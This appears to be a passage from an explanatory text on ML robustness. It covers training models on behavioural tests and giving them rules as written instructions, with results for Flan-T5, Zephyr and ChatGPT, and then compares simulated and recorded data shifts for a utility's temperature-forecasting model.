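The training schedule strongly affected performance on ordinary data. Averaged over techniques and tasks, models that trained first on ordinary data and then only on the tests scored 67.5% on ordinary data. Models that trained on a mixture from the start scored 76.3%, and those that trained on ordinary data first and then on a mixture scored 88.0%. The last schedule lowered scores by only 0.5 to 1.7 points compared with no training on the tests. Developers who train on shifted data should likewise include ordinary data.

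### How a model can pass the tests and get worse

Some models passed the tests in unintended ways. For example, a model that always gives the same answer passes every invariance test. In one experiment, the researchers left all tests with known answers out of training. The resulting sentiment model classified 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, although only 47% were. On the left-out tests, it classified only 0.3% as negative, although 43% were.

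Training on one rule can also worsen performance on a related one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are the same question, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. A model trained only on pairs of the first kind may learn to label every pair with swapped names a duplicate. It would then get every pair of the second kind wrong, which is worse than it would do with no training on either kind.

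Drift and seasonality are a similar pair, because a model should respond differently to the same rise in the readings depending on which one caused it. If a utility trains its model on drift alone, the model will respond too little to real warmth, as the slope of −17.2 in the linear example shows.

Luz de Araujo and Roth had no dataset from another domain, so they used held-out functionalities and classes to represent behaviour that nobody wrote tests for. Their results strongly support a benefit on the rule used in training, which agrees with the guided training results in the NOMOS study. For related rules, the benefit depends on the task and the training schedule. They advise against training on behavioural tests with the methods available at the time.

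### Giving a model the rule as an instruction

Developers can also give a language model a rule in words, without any training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, wrote 144 short instructions, one for each functionality in four test suites. One instruction, for example, is that typing errors in a question are irrelevant to the answer. They added the instructions to prompts for seven models and again left some out, either the one that applied to the test case or every instruction in its class.

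The table compares prompts that contain solved examples of the task to the same prompts with the instructions added. The scores are averages of G, in percent, over all tasks and over prompts with and without the relevant instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Examples only | Examples and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 80 million | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 250 million | 56.6 | 55.0 |
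| Flan-T5 Large | 780 million | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Not disclosed | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The instructions helped the models with 3 billion or more parameters by one to two points and slightly harmed the smaller ones. No model improved on every task. Flan-T5 XXL's score on one hate speech dataset rose from 44.3 to 51.1, but its score on duplicate questions fell from 84.7 to 82.3.

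The benefit carried over to related rules much better than it did after training. On the same hate speech dataset, Flan-T5 XXL scored 51.3 without the instruction that applied to the case and 50.9 without that instruction's whole class. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it can't overfit to the listed rules as a trained model can. But if leaving out the relevant instruction makes so little difference, the model may not be applying individual rules. The researchers conclude that the set of instructions as a whole matters more than the most relevant one.

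Instructions worked best for conventions of the task, such as when to call a sentence neutral, and worst for language skills that are hard to teach in a sentence of instruction, such as handling negation or working out who a pronoun refers to. Asking a model to state which rule applied and why usually lowered its score. ChatGPT's score fell from 60.9 to 50.9.

These models all date from 2022 and 2023, so the 3-billion-parameter threshold may not hold for current ones. The study also concerns written rules for text, and a forecasting model that accepts only numbers can't process written instructions, such as one about its thermometer.

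### From simulated shifts to recorded ones

Two studies from earlier sections tested training on recorded shifts. In the road traffic study, adding weekends to Graph WaveNet's training data nearly halved its weekend error, which is evidence that training on a shift helps with that same shift. Landers trained gas classifiers to resist early drift, and they also improved on the same kind of shift, but their improvement extended to real ageing that the training data did not contain.

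Taori and colleagues' study of photographs is relevant to domains that no rule describes. Altering the training images improved a ResNet-50 by nearly 17 points on simulated corruptions but raised its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by less than one point, so very little of the gain carried over to photographs that differed in ways the training had not imitated.

The utility could run a similar comparison for its own model. It would train pairs of models with the same random seed, one with simulated drift and one without, and compare them in four tests:

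1. Winter hours with simulated offsets that neither model has seen.
2. Winter hours with a simulated stuck thermometer.
3. Recorded readings from an old thermometer kept beside a new one.
4. Accurate records from a neighbouring town.

If the model improved only on the simulated offsets, this would be evidence only that the training helps with shifts generated by the same rule. If it also improved on the stuck thermometer, this would show that the benefit transfers to a related fault. Results on the old thermometer would show whether the simulation resembled real ageing. Only the neighbouring town would test the model on a domain that the drift rule did not describe. In the linear example, the model trained with offsets would probably do worse there, because its slope would also be too shallow for that town if residents respond to cold in the same way.
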